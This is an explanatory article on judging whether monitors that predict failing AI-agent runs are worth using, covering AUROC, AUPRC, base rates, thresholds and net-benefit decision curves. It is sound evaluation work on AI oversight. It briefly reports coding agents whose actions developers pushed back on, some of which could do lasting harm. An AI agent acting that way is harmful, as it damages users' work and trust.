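# How to tell whether a monitor that predicts rare AI failures is useful

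## What a failure monitor does and how its alarms are counted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command, often dozens of times before it stops. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to outcome (papers also call it a trajectory, trace or rollout). A failure monitor is a second program that scores a run in progress for the risk that it will end in failure. The operator sets a threshold, and if the score passes it, the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm leads to an intervention, in which the run is stopped, restarted or reviewed by a person. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes much the same arrangement, in which automated tracking flags anomalies and then halts the agent or escalates to a person.

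Researchers commonly grade such monitors by AUROC, a single measure of ranking, as Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. An operator wants to know whether the work goes better with the monitor on, which AUROC does not measure.

### A monitor on a software-repair agent

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that repair software. One of these agents runs on the model Qwen3.6-27B and works on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from real code repositories. It has at most 100 steps per problem and succeeds if its final patch passes the official tests.

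The monitor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with the agent's 27 billion. At each step, it receives the problem description, the agent's last eight steps (reasoning, command and output), and the latest step that produced a patch. It then estimates whether the run will succeed and what share of the tests that the bug breaks would now pass. A simple regression combines these two estimates with how far along the run is to give a probability of failure. If that probability is too high, the step counts as a vote for stopping. The monitor ignores the first 20 steps, where the scores are noisy. After that, the alarm goes off once the votes reach a set number, either in total or in a row.

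The intervention is a restart, which stops the old run and starts the same model again without the old conversation. The model gets the old run's code edits as a patch, not applied at the start, which it may inspect, apply or ignore.

Shi and Assunção (2026) argue in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that the right response to an alarm depends on why the run is failing. If most models fail the task, the operator should stop the run or call a person. If this model is weak, a stronger one should take over. A plain retry makes sense only when a capable model has had a bad attempt. An operator can't distinguish these cases from a single failure score.

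A failure monitor does all of this before anyone knows the outcome, unlike a program that checks finished work. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agent auditing built around that difference, with separate tests for the agent's configuration before a run, the growing record during it and the complete record afterwards. The tasks on complete records include identifying which step went wrong, while those on growing records are to predict whether the run will fail or detect whether a fault has just occurred. Checking after the fact is still useful. OpenAI reviews its own internal coding agents that way, according to the trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand, and hopes eventually to check actions before the agents take them. But checking a finished run can't prevent its failure, so a good score on complete records is weak evidence that a program would work as a failure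 monitor.

### Alarms against outcomes

Wang and colleagues tested their monitor on 100 tasks with five runs each. In one setting they tuned it so that at most about 5% of successful runs would raise an alarm. Scaled up from their percentages to 1,000 runs of the Qwen3.6-27B agent, the result is this:

| | Run fails | Run succeeds | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 102 (true alarms) | 32 (false alarms) | 134 |
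| No alarm | 232 (missed failures) | 634 | 866 |
| All runs | 334 | 666 | 1,000 |

Four rates come straight off the table.

- The base rate (π) is the share of runs that fail when nobody intervenes: 334 of 1,000, or 33.4%.
- The true positive rate (TPR, also recall) is the share of failing runs that raise an alarm: 102 of 334, or 30.5%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of successful runs that raise an alarm: 32 of 666, or 4.8%.
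- Precision is the share of alarms that fall on runs that would fail: 102 of 134, or 76.1%.

The FPR is the share of successful runs that set off an alarm, which is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false (1 minus precision). Here the FPR is under 5%, but nearly a quarter of the alarms (32 of 134) are false.

"Positive" in these names means a failure, as a positive medical test means disease. Papers are not always consistent about this. Wang and colleagues label successful runs 1 when training their monitor, but count failures as the positives when reporting its alarms. If success were the positive class and the absence of an alarm counted as predicting success, the same table would give a recall of 95% (634 of 666), which would make a monitor that misses more than two thirds of failures look excellent.

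Each run counts once here, no matter how many steps the monitor scored. The resulting false positive rate is therefore per run and can't be compared with a per-step rate.

The table doesn't show when each alarm came. On a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, Wang and colleagues compared their monitor with a crude rule that uses only the step count. At the 5% setting, both caught 34.7% of failures with a precision of 88.2%, so their tables would be identical. But the monitor's alarms came earlier, so stopping the agent at them saved 15.7% of all tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure a model's work), compared with 10.9% for the crude rule.

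To fill in the table, we also need to know how each run would have ended without intervention. Recorded runs that were left to finish provide this information. Once a monitor starts stopping runs in live use, we no longer have it for the runs that triggered an alarm.

### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold catches more failures and raises more false alarms. Wang and colleagues report five settings, and the same scaling to 1,000 runs gives:

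| Target FPR | True alarms | False alarms | TPR | Actual FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 102 | 32 | 30.5% | 4.8% | 76.1% |
| 10% | 152 | 66 | 45.5% | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| 15% | 194 | 98 | 58.1% | 14.7% | 66.4% |
| 20% | 210 | 130 | 62.9% | 19.5% | 61.8% |
| 25% | 228 | 160 | 68.3% | 24.0% | 58.8% |

Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It goes from the corner where no run raises an alarm to the corner where every run does, and a monitor that scores at random stays on the diagonal between them. Plotting precision against recall for the same thresholds gives the precision-recall curve. The five rows above are points on curves like these, except that Wang and colleagues searched over the voting rule as well as the threshold at each setting.

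The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. A random monitor would have an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC of about the base rate, which is 0.33 here.

Both areas average over thresholds, but an operator has to pick a single threshold. In the table, going from the 5% to the 10% setting adds 50 true alarms and 34 false ones. Going from 15% to 25% adds 34 true alarms and 62 false ones, so nearly two in three of the extra alarms interrupt a run that would have succeeded. Whether the extra true alarms are worth those interruptions depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

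### Failure rates on benchmarks and in use

The 33.4% base rate is for one agent on one benchmark. Failure rates on benchmarks are often higher. In the three public collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used for their main analysis, 83%, 52% and 58% of runs fail.

Everyday use looks different. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions got 50 or more. Treating everything below 50 as a failure would put the base rate at 12.5%. This is a soft number. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, abandoned sessions may be missing, and a developer can correct the agent halfway through, which changes what a session's outcome measures. (The automated rating itself seems less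 of a worry, since human annotators put 88 of 100 sampled sessions at 50 or above.)

The base rate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In the same SWE-chat data, users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes of a developer visibly pushing back against what the agent had done in 20,574 real sessions, or about 78 per 100 sessions. But 90.5% of these episodes wasted effort and reduced trust rather than causing irreversible damage, which leaves fewer than eight per 100 sessions that could have done lasting harm. On the same sessions, the base rate for a monitor of wasted effort would be perhaps ten times the base rate for a monitor of lasting harm.

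For some failures the rate is probably far lower still. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of runs, and that many of them came from deliberate tests by staff. The number of alerts is not the base rate of failures, because it leaves out any failures the monitor missed.

Precision changes with the base rate even when the monitor stays the same. If the TPR and FPR from the two-by-two table held at a base rate of 1%, 1,000 runs would produce about 3 true alarms and 48 false ones, and precision would drop from 76% to 6%.

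### Three questions for the evidence

To call a monitor useful, one needs answers to three questions:

1. Does the score rank failing runs above successful ones?
2. Are the alarms worth their cost at the real base rate?
3. Does the intervention improve the outcome?

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks failures above successes, but the result depends on which runs are compared. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two tasks from the Django web framework, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent solves one task nine times and the other once. Suppose each run's score is its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, regardless of what happens in the run. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs. The failure scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, no better than chance, because all the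 task's runs have the same score. The score identifies the harder task but gives no information about which attempts at it are going wrong. Shi and Assunção found the same pattern at scale. A score based only on how often other models fail a task reached an AUROC of 0.92, while their predictors that read the run reached about 0.62.

Whether a monitor is worth using depends partly on things that no ranking metric measures, such as how much of people's attention it takes up, the value of the good runs it cuts short and the damage from the failures it misses. Partnership on AI's report warns that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures.

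Even accurate alarms that use few resources do no good if the intervention does not work. In Wang and colleagues' 25% setting, 388 of every 1,000 runs raised an alarm. Calculating from their percentages, restarting those runs with the old edits available turned about 66 failures into successes and lost about 14 runs that would have succeeded. Restarting the same runs from scratch turned about 46 failures into successes and lost about 44 runs that would have succeeded. With the same monitor and alarms, the agent's success rate therefore rose by 5.2 percentage points when the old edits were available and by 0.2 when it started from scratch.

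Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show mathematically that a monitor with a fixed 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, assuming that a restart is independent of the old run and monitoring is free. Both results are possible if, for example, half of all runs fail and the monitor raises an alarm on 90% of failures and 10% of successes. In 100 runs, that makes 45 true alarms and 5 false ones, and the operator restarts all 50 runs. If restarts never succeed, the operator loses the 5 runs that would have succeeded. If 80% of restarts succeed, the operator gets 40 successes instead of those 5, a net gain of 35.

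Intervening can do more harm than good in practice. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares matched runs with and without an intervention. In one test on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the intervention rescued 7 failing runs but caused 11 otherwise successful ones to fail.

No single kind of evidence covers all three questions. A mathematical result like Jain and Vedam's identifies the quantities that matter, but somebody still has to measure them for a given monitor. An operator can use recorded runs with known outcomes to test ranking directly and to measure the TPR and FPR for a cost calculation, but must get the base rate and the costs from elsewhere. On their own, these runs don't show what an intervention would have done. Records of monitors in use give the real number of alarms and some idea of the work they cause.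 However, they don't include missed failures unless someone finds them another way, and they don't show what would have happened without each intervention.

Experiments that turn the intervention on and off measure its effect only for the tasks and base rate tested. Wang and colleagues ran theirs in a setting where a third of runs fail. If only one run in a hundred failed, there would be few failures for the same restart to rescue and many good runs it could spoil.

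## What AUROC and AUPRC measure when failures are rare

Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alarm given a failure into the chance of a failure given an alarm, explains why the precision of Wang and colleagues' monitor would drop so far at a base rate of 1%. Of all runs, a share π × TPR fail and raise an alarm, while a share (1 − π) × FPR succeed and raise one anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

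precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The same relation is easier to read as a ratio:

true alarms per false alarm = (TPR / FPR) × (π / (1 − π))

The first factor, TPR/FPR, describes the monitor at its threshold, and the second is the odds of failure in the work being monitored. At a base rate of 0.1%, those odds are 1/999, so the TPR must be 999 times the FPR for even half the alarms to be true. A monitor that caught every failure would still need an FPR of about 0.1% or lower.

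### Two monitors with one threshold each

Take two hypothetical monitors. Monitor A has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. Monitor B has a TPR of only 0.50, but its FPR is 0.001. The formula gives these precisions:

| Base rate | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% |

In 100,000 runs at a base rate of 0.1%, 100 runs fail. Monitor A raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, and monitor B raises 50 true alarms and about 100 false ones. A therefore catches 40 more failures than B but raises about 4,900 more false alarms, or about 122 for each extra failure caught. Whether A is the better choice depends on how much harm a missed failure does.

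With a single threshold, the ROC curve is two straight lines joining the monitor's one point to the corner where no run raises an alarm and the corner where every run does. The area under the curve is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which is 0.925 for A and 0.75 for B. This formula doesn't include the base rate, so A has the higher AUROC even when failures are so rare that 98% of its alarms are false.

### Why the base rate drops out of AUROC

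The TPR is the share of failing runs that the monitor flags, and the FPR is the share of successful runs that it flags, so adding more successes of the same kind changes neither. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show this in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* by simulating scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. The ROC curves were the same for both datasets. But at one point on one curve, 500 true alarms came with 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data, so precision dropped from about 75% to about 25%.

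Some researchers want a metric that doesn't change with the base rate. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses AUROC to compare predictions of complications that occur at different rates, while noting that AUROC is insensitive to the precision achievable at any given rate. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC altogether because of this insensitivity, since a small FPR can still produce many false detections. Both are right about the arithmetic. AUROC can help show whether a monitor picks up any signal of failure, but an operator deciding whether to switch the monitor on must also account for the base rate.

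AUROC stays the same when the failure rate changes only if the distribution of scores among failures and the distribution among successes both stay the same. Moving from a benchmark to everyday work changes the tasks as well as the failure rate, so AUROC can change too.

Rare failures also make a measured AUROC noisy, although they don't change its expected value. For a monitor that scores at random, the standard formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.09 on a recording with 10 failures and 990 successes. An AUROC of 0.6 on such a recording would therefore be weak evidence that the monitor does better than chance.

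### The part of the curve an operator would use

Hand (2009) points out in *Measuring classifier performance* that AUROC is the average TPR across all false positive rates, weighted equally. If an operator can tolerate an FPR of at most 1%, choosing monitors by AUROC means using an average in which 99% of the range consists of false positive rates they can't accept. For monitor A, which has an FPR of 5%, less than 3% of the area under the ROC curve lies below that rate.

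Classifiers with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a given FPR. Two of Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulated classifiers both have an AUROC of 0.8, but the score distributions they give imply that, at an FPR of 1%, one catches about 32% of positives and the other about 4%. By an FPR of 50% the ROC curves have crossed, and the first classifier catches 84% of positives while the second catches 94%.

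Partial AUROC is the obvious repair. It counts only the area up to a chosen limit on the FPR, an idea that Hand traces to McClish (1989) and to Dodd and Pepe (2003). Dividing the partial area by the limit gives the average TPR over the range that is left. For the two hypothetical monitors the results are:

| Highest FPR counted | Average TPR of A | Average TPR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 48% |
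| 5% | 45% | 51% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 100% (full AUROC) | 92.5% | 75% |

A does badly at the 1% limit because its only threshold has an FPR of 5%. To get down to 1%, the operator would have to ignore four in five of its alarms at random, which would leave a TPR of 18%.

B does better at the first two limits and A at the others, so which one looks better depends on the limit. Partial AUROC doesn't determine which limit to use. An operator who has a base rate can use the ratio formula above to find the largest FPR compatible with a given precision. Without a base rate, a limit of 5% or 10% is only a convention, and it's very loose if the base rate is 0.1%.

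### Hand's objection about costs

Hand's main complaint is more basic than the choice of range and concerns how missed failures are weighed against false alarms. The best threshold depends on how many times worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, for example, the best threshold is the score at which one run in ten fails. Someone who doesn't know this ratio can average the loss over many plausible ratios, using the best threshold for each.

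Hand shows that AUROC is equivalent to averaging a classifier's loss over thresholds, with each threshold weighted by the share of cases to which the classifier gives that score. Since each threshold corresponds to a cost ratio, the weights on the cost ratios also depend on the classifier. Suppose one monitor gives accurate risks that all lie below 5%, and another gives accurate risks spread between 0 and 60%. AUROC then averages the first monitor's losses over operators who would intervene at a risk of 5% or less, and the second's over a range that includes operators who would intervene only if failure was more likely than not. But the cost of a missed failure depends on the work being done, so it can't change with the choice of monitor. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

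His alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of cost ratios for every classifier. He gives examples in which the H measure ranks classifiers differently from AUROC.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the trouble comes from assuming the best threshold every time. They draw the cost ratio from a uniform distribution and, separately, set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen case. The expected loss is then

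2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2

and neither distribution depends on the classifier, in the sense that the recipe is the same for all. A higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss.

This answers the objection that AUROC is incoherent, but it assumes an operator who sets the threshold without looking at the costs. AUROC also has little effect on the expected loss when failures are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, going from a random monitor to a perfect one lowers the expected loss from 0.500 to 0.499. In Flach and colleagues' second version, the uniform distribution is over the costs and the class sizes combined, and the expected loss is (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4 at any base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, the midpoint of that distribution represents an operator for whom one missed failure is as bad as 999 false alarms.

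Hand's objection is a reason not to treat AUROC as a summary of how much loss a monitor prevents. Partial AUROC has the same weakness within the range it covers. AUROC can still be read as the chance that a failure scores higher than a success, as Flach and colleagues also stress.

### The case for AUPRC

The usual advice for rare positives is to look at precision and recall instead. Much of it goes back to *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006), which observes that when negatives are plentiful, a large change in the number of false positives barely changes the FPR. It does change precision, which depends on the number of false positives relative to true positives.

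They also prove that the two plots contain the same information for a fixed data set. Each point on one curve corresponds to a point on the other, except where recall is zero. If one classifier's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either. Two monitors can therefore rank in opposite orders on the two areas only if their curves cross.

When two ROC curves cross, AUROC and AUPRC can disagree sharply about which ranking is better. Davis and Goadrich construct two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the second has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first ranking puts more than half the positives near the very top, which raises its AUPRC a lot but its AUROC only a little.

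Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar reversal in real data when they re-tested programs that search for microRNA genes. On a set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of 0.054. Someone choosing by AUROC would have picked RNAmicro, even though nearly all its detections were false. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106, and was the only program with usable precision at any reasonable recall (around 25% for each).

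Joining points on a precision-recall plot with straight lines gives the wrong area, because precision doesn't change linearly with recall. This error matters for monitors with few thresholds. In an example with a single measured point, Davis and Goadrich get an area of 0.50 with a straight line and 0.031 with the correct curve.

Recent papers still give this advice. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, says the precision-recall curve is often more informative for skewed data. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for imbalanced classification, credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing that the area under that curve is the more informative number.

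### The reply by McDermott and colleagues

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, deny that imbalance is a reason to prefer AUPRC. Their argument starts from a pair of formulas. Take the score of each failing run in turn as the threshold t, and average over the failing runs:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / alarm rate(t)]

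The alarm rate is the share of all runs that score above t. Multiplying the FPR by (1 − π) and dividing by the alarm rate gives the share of alarms that are false, so by the second formula, AUPRC is the average precision at the failures' scores. Apart from the base rate, AUPRC differs from AUROC only in dividing the FPR by the alarm rate. The alarm rate is small at high thresholds, so a false alarm there lowers AUPRC much more than one near the bottom of the ranking.

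McDermott and colleagues then compare how much AUROC and AUPRC improve when different ranking mistakes are fixed. They define a mistake as a successful run that scores just above a failed one, with no other run between them, and fixing it means swapping the two. Every swap raises AUROC by the same amount, but according to their theorem, swaps at higher scores always raise AUPRC more.

Suppose a monitor ranks 1,000 runs by predicted risk of failure, and 10 of them are failures. If a success is ranked first and a failure second, swapping them raises AUPRC by 0.05. If the lowest-ranked failure is in place 501, just below a success, swapping those two raises AUPRC by about 0.000004. Each swap raises AUROC by about 0.0001.

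The theorem is slightly too strong as stated. Suppose a monitor ranks five successes first, followed by a failure, a success and a second failure. Calculated as average precision, AUPRC is 0.208. Swapping the first failure with the success just above it raises AUPRC to 0.225, while doing the same for the second failure raises it to 0.226. AUPRC does tend to increase more when mistakes at high scores are fixed, but this can fail when many successes rank above the first failure, as may well happen when failures are rare and the monitor is poor.

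McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a laboratory can test only its most promising molecules. They recommend AUROC when misses matter more, or when nobody yet knows how the classifier will be used.

This guidance favours AUPRC for a monitor whose alarms call a busy engineer, and the rarity of failures matters there only because it makes false alarms numerous. It favours AUROC for a monitor guarding against an irreversible loss. The second recommendation seems less secure, because under the same guidance an operator who fears misses should care most about mistakes at low scores, and AUROC gives those the same weight as any other mistakes.

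When an operator uses a fixed threshold, swapping two neighbouring runs changes the alarms only if the threshold lies between them. If the monitor raises alarms for the top 20 runs, neither the swap at the top nor the one at place 501 changes them, though the swap at the top adds 0.05 to AUPRC.

### Groups with different base rates

McDermott and colleagues also consider data that mix a group where positives are frequent with a group where they are rare. They prove that if the scores in the rare-positive group are accurate probabilities, and positives there become rare enough, the single fix that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be within the frequent-positive group.

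The first test used synthetic data with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%, and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. One version repeatedly fixed whichever mistake raised the chosen metric most. Another, closer to real model selection, generated 15 random reshufflings of the ranking at each step and kept the best. Across 20 data sets, selecting by AUROC improved both groups about equally. Selecting by AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate, and in the reshuffling version the other group's ranking got worse.

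The evidence from real data is weaker. It comes from models trained on four public data sets used in fairness research, each split by sex and by race. The test was whether a high overall AUPRC went with a larger advantage for the group with more positives. Results were mixed where the groups' base rates were similar. The effect grew with the difference in base rates (a rank correlation of 0.905), but that figure comes from only eight combinations of data set and attribute, and the base rates differed much less than the fivefold difference in the simulation.

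For failure monitors, the groups could be kinds of task. Selecting a monitor by AUPRC would tend to favour improvements on the tasks that the agent often fails, at the expense of routine tasks that it rarely fails. That is no injustice to anyone, and it may even be what an operator with limited attention wants. It becomes a problem if the rare failures on routine tasks are the costly ones. (How far either area reflects differences between tasks rather than between runs is a separate matter.)

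### After the dispute

To study how the advice spread, McDermott and colleagues used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers, and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cite no source for this, and 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim. The claim is most often misattributed to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at the precision-recall curve but never said that its area should replace AUROC. The distinction matters because an operator can choose a threshold from the curve but not from its area.

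Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) defend the ROC curve in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They argue from simulations and a case study that people who call it unsuitable for imbalanced data misunderstand how it differs from the precision-recall curve.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on a competition to detect early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, accepts McDermott and colleagues' point that neither AUROC nor AUPRC is always preferable, and adds that neither shows the burden of false alarms. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on detecting a rare heart condition, still selects models by average precision, because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases. McDermott and colleagues could accept this reason, which is based on how the tool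 is used, as long as missed cases are not the main worry.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* raises a more direct objection to AUPRC. An operator who wants to limit the share of alarms that are false needs the highest recall available under that limit. AUPRC instead measures how small the false share can be at each level of recall and averages over all levels, including many at which the false share exceeds the limit. This seems to be the same defect that AUROC has with false positive rates.

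### Comparing AUPRC between data sets

A random monitor's AUPRC roughly equals the base rate, so the same value can be excellent on one data set and worthless on another. Among the collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, an AUPRC of 0.80 would be below chance where 83% of runs fail and well above chance where 52% do. Rare failures lower the AUPRC of imperfect monitors, but a perfect monitor scores 1.0 at any base rate, as *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* notes.

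The hypothetical monitors show how much the value can move with no change in the monitor:

| Base rate | AUPRC of A | AUPRC of B | Random monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.17 | 0.001 |

The ranking of the two monitors also changes with the failure rate. A would have the higher AUPRC on a benchmark where half the runs fail, but B would have the higher AUPRC in work where one run in a hundred fails. Reporting AUPRC instead of AUROC therefore doesn't account for the rarity of failures if the recorded runs fail at a benchmark's rate.

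Dividing AUPRC by the base rate helps a little, and *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* reports this ratio to show the gain over chance. But the ratio still can't be compared across base rates, because its maximum is the inverse of the base rate, 1/π, which is 2 at a base rate of 50% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Monitor A's ratio rises from 1.8 to about 16 between those base rates. The precision-recall-gain curve instead rescales both axes against the base rate. *meval* (2025), which describes a statistical toolbox, reports that the area under this curve is often undefined when samples are small and positives are rare.

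A better method is to recalculate precision for the base rate expected in use, by putting the TPR and FPR measured at each threshold on the recorded runs into the formula at the start. Giving each recorded success extra weight is equivalent. For example, going from Wang and colleagues' base rate of 33.4% to 1% means counting each success, and therefore each false alarm, about 50 times.

That weighting also magnifies sampling error. Wang and colleagues' test had about 333 successful runs. If a monitor raised no false alarms on 333 independent successes, its true FPR could still be as high as 0.9% (the 95% upper confidence limit). With a TPR of 30% and a base rate of 0.1%, its precision in use could be from about 3% to 100%.

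## Weighing missed failures against false alarms

In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. From March to May, usually twice a day, he had judged for each of 18 districts whether conditions favoured a tornado. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results in one table:

| | Tornado | No tornado | All |
|---|---|---|---|
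| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| All | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Even a table this small is easy to misread. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather-research centre, correctly gives the share of tornado forecasts that were false alarms as 72%, but wrongly presents an odds ratio of 45 as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit. In the table, those odds are 28 to 72.

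Finley's critics proposed other scores. Gilbert's gave the forecasts 0.22 out of 1, and one by the philosopher C. S. Peirce, which is TPR minus FPR, gave them 0.52. Peirce's paper, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884), also gives a formula for the average profit per prediction. Murphy thinks this may be the first analysis of what weather forecasts are worth in money.

Suppose people gain G by preparing for a tornado that comes and lose H by preparing for one that doesn't. The average net gain per forecast is then (28G − 72H)/2,803. Never forecasting a tornado gains nothing, so Finley's forecasts were useful to anyone whose G was more than about 2.6 times their H. That could easily be true of tornado warnings, even though his forecasts were less accurate than never forecasting a tornado. In 1890 another writer, Nichols, added that the forecasts should be compared with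 what people would do without them, judging from experience and the look of the sky.

### The risk at which intervening pays

The operator of a failure monitor has the same problem. Let G be what the operator gains by intervening on a run that would fail, and H what they lose by intervening on a run that would succeed. If a run has a probability p of failing, intervening on it gains pG − (1 − p)H on average. This is positive when p/(1 − p) is greater than H/G, or equivalently when

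p > H/(G + H)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, p_t. Rearranging gives H/G = p_t/(1 − p_t), so p_t determines how many false alarms one true alarm is worth. An operator with a p_t of 1% would accept up to 99 false alarms to catch one failure.

A simple case is an intervention that costs the same whether or not the run would have failed. If a review costs $5 and always prevents the failure, and a failure costs $500, then G is $495, H is $5 and p_t is 1%. For any intervention like this, p_t is its cost divided by the cost of a failure. Stopping a run is different because stopping a good run also loses its result. The operator has to include that loss in H, which raises p_t.

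### Net benefit and the decision curve

Over N runs with TP true alarms and FP false alarms, the total gain from the monitor is TP × G − FP × H. Dividing by N × G gives the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

Net benefit is measured in true alarms per run. A net benefit of 40 per 100,000 runs means the monitor is as useful as one that raises 40 true alarms and no false ones in that many runs.

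Over 100,000 runs, of which 100 fail, monitor A raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, while monitor B raises 50 true alarms and about 100 false ones. At a p_t of 1%, each false alarm cancels 1/99 of a true one, so the net benefit is about 40 for A (90 − 50) and 49 for B (50 − 1). If a review costs $5 and a failure costs $500, the 100 failures would cost $50,000 without intervention. Each true alarm saves $495 after the cost of the review, so multiplying the unrounded net benefits by $495 gives savings of about $19,600 for A and $24,300 for B.

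A decision curve plots net benefit against p_t. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, credit the method to Vickers and Elkin, who introduced it for medical predictions in 2006. The plot also has a line for intervening on every run and another for never intervening, which is zero everywhere. These are the values per 100,000 runs:

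| p_t | False alarms worth one true alarm | Monitor A | Monitor B | Always intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 89.5 | 50.0 | 90.0 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 85.0 | 49.9 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 64.9 | 49.5 | −402 |
| 1% | 99 | 39.5 | 49.0 | −909 |
| 2% | 49 | −11.9 | 48.0 | −1,939 |
| 10% | 9 | −465 | 38.9 | −11,000 |
| 50% | 1 | −4,905 | −49.9 | −99,800 |

When p_t is 2%, using monitor A is worse than using no monitor. A beats monitor B only when p_t is below about 0.8%, where one missed failure is at least as bad as 122 false alarms. When p_t is as low as 0.01%, the operator does slightly better by intervening on every run than by using either monitor.

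The line for always intervening crosses zero where p_t equals the base rate. Without a monitor, an operator whose p_t is above the base rate would leave every run alone, and one whose p_t is below it would intervene every time. As in Nichols's point about the look of the sky, a monitor is useful only if it does better than what the operator would do without it.

Comparing a monitor with never intervening doesn't require the full formula. Net benefit is positive when TP × (1 − p_t) is greater than FP × p_t. Adding TP × p_t to both sides gives TP > p_t × (TP + FP), so

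net benefit > 0 exactly when precision > p_t

Each monitor's curve crosses zero when p_t equals its precision, which is 1.8% for A and 33.4% for B. Precision depends on the base rate, so a monitor that passes this test on a benchmark can fail it in everyday work. The test also doesn't determine which monitor is better. B has higher precision, but A is worth more to an operator whose p_t is 0.5%.

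Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to setting p_t at 50%. Gilbert's comparison shows only that Finley's forecasts, with a precision of 28%, are worse than none at that threshold. Peirce's TPR minus FPR also implies a threshold, because it equals the net benefit at a p_t equal to the base rate, divided by the base rate. Where one run in 1,000 fails, it counts a missed failure as 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and A scores far higher (0.85) than B (0.50).

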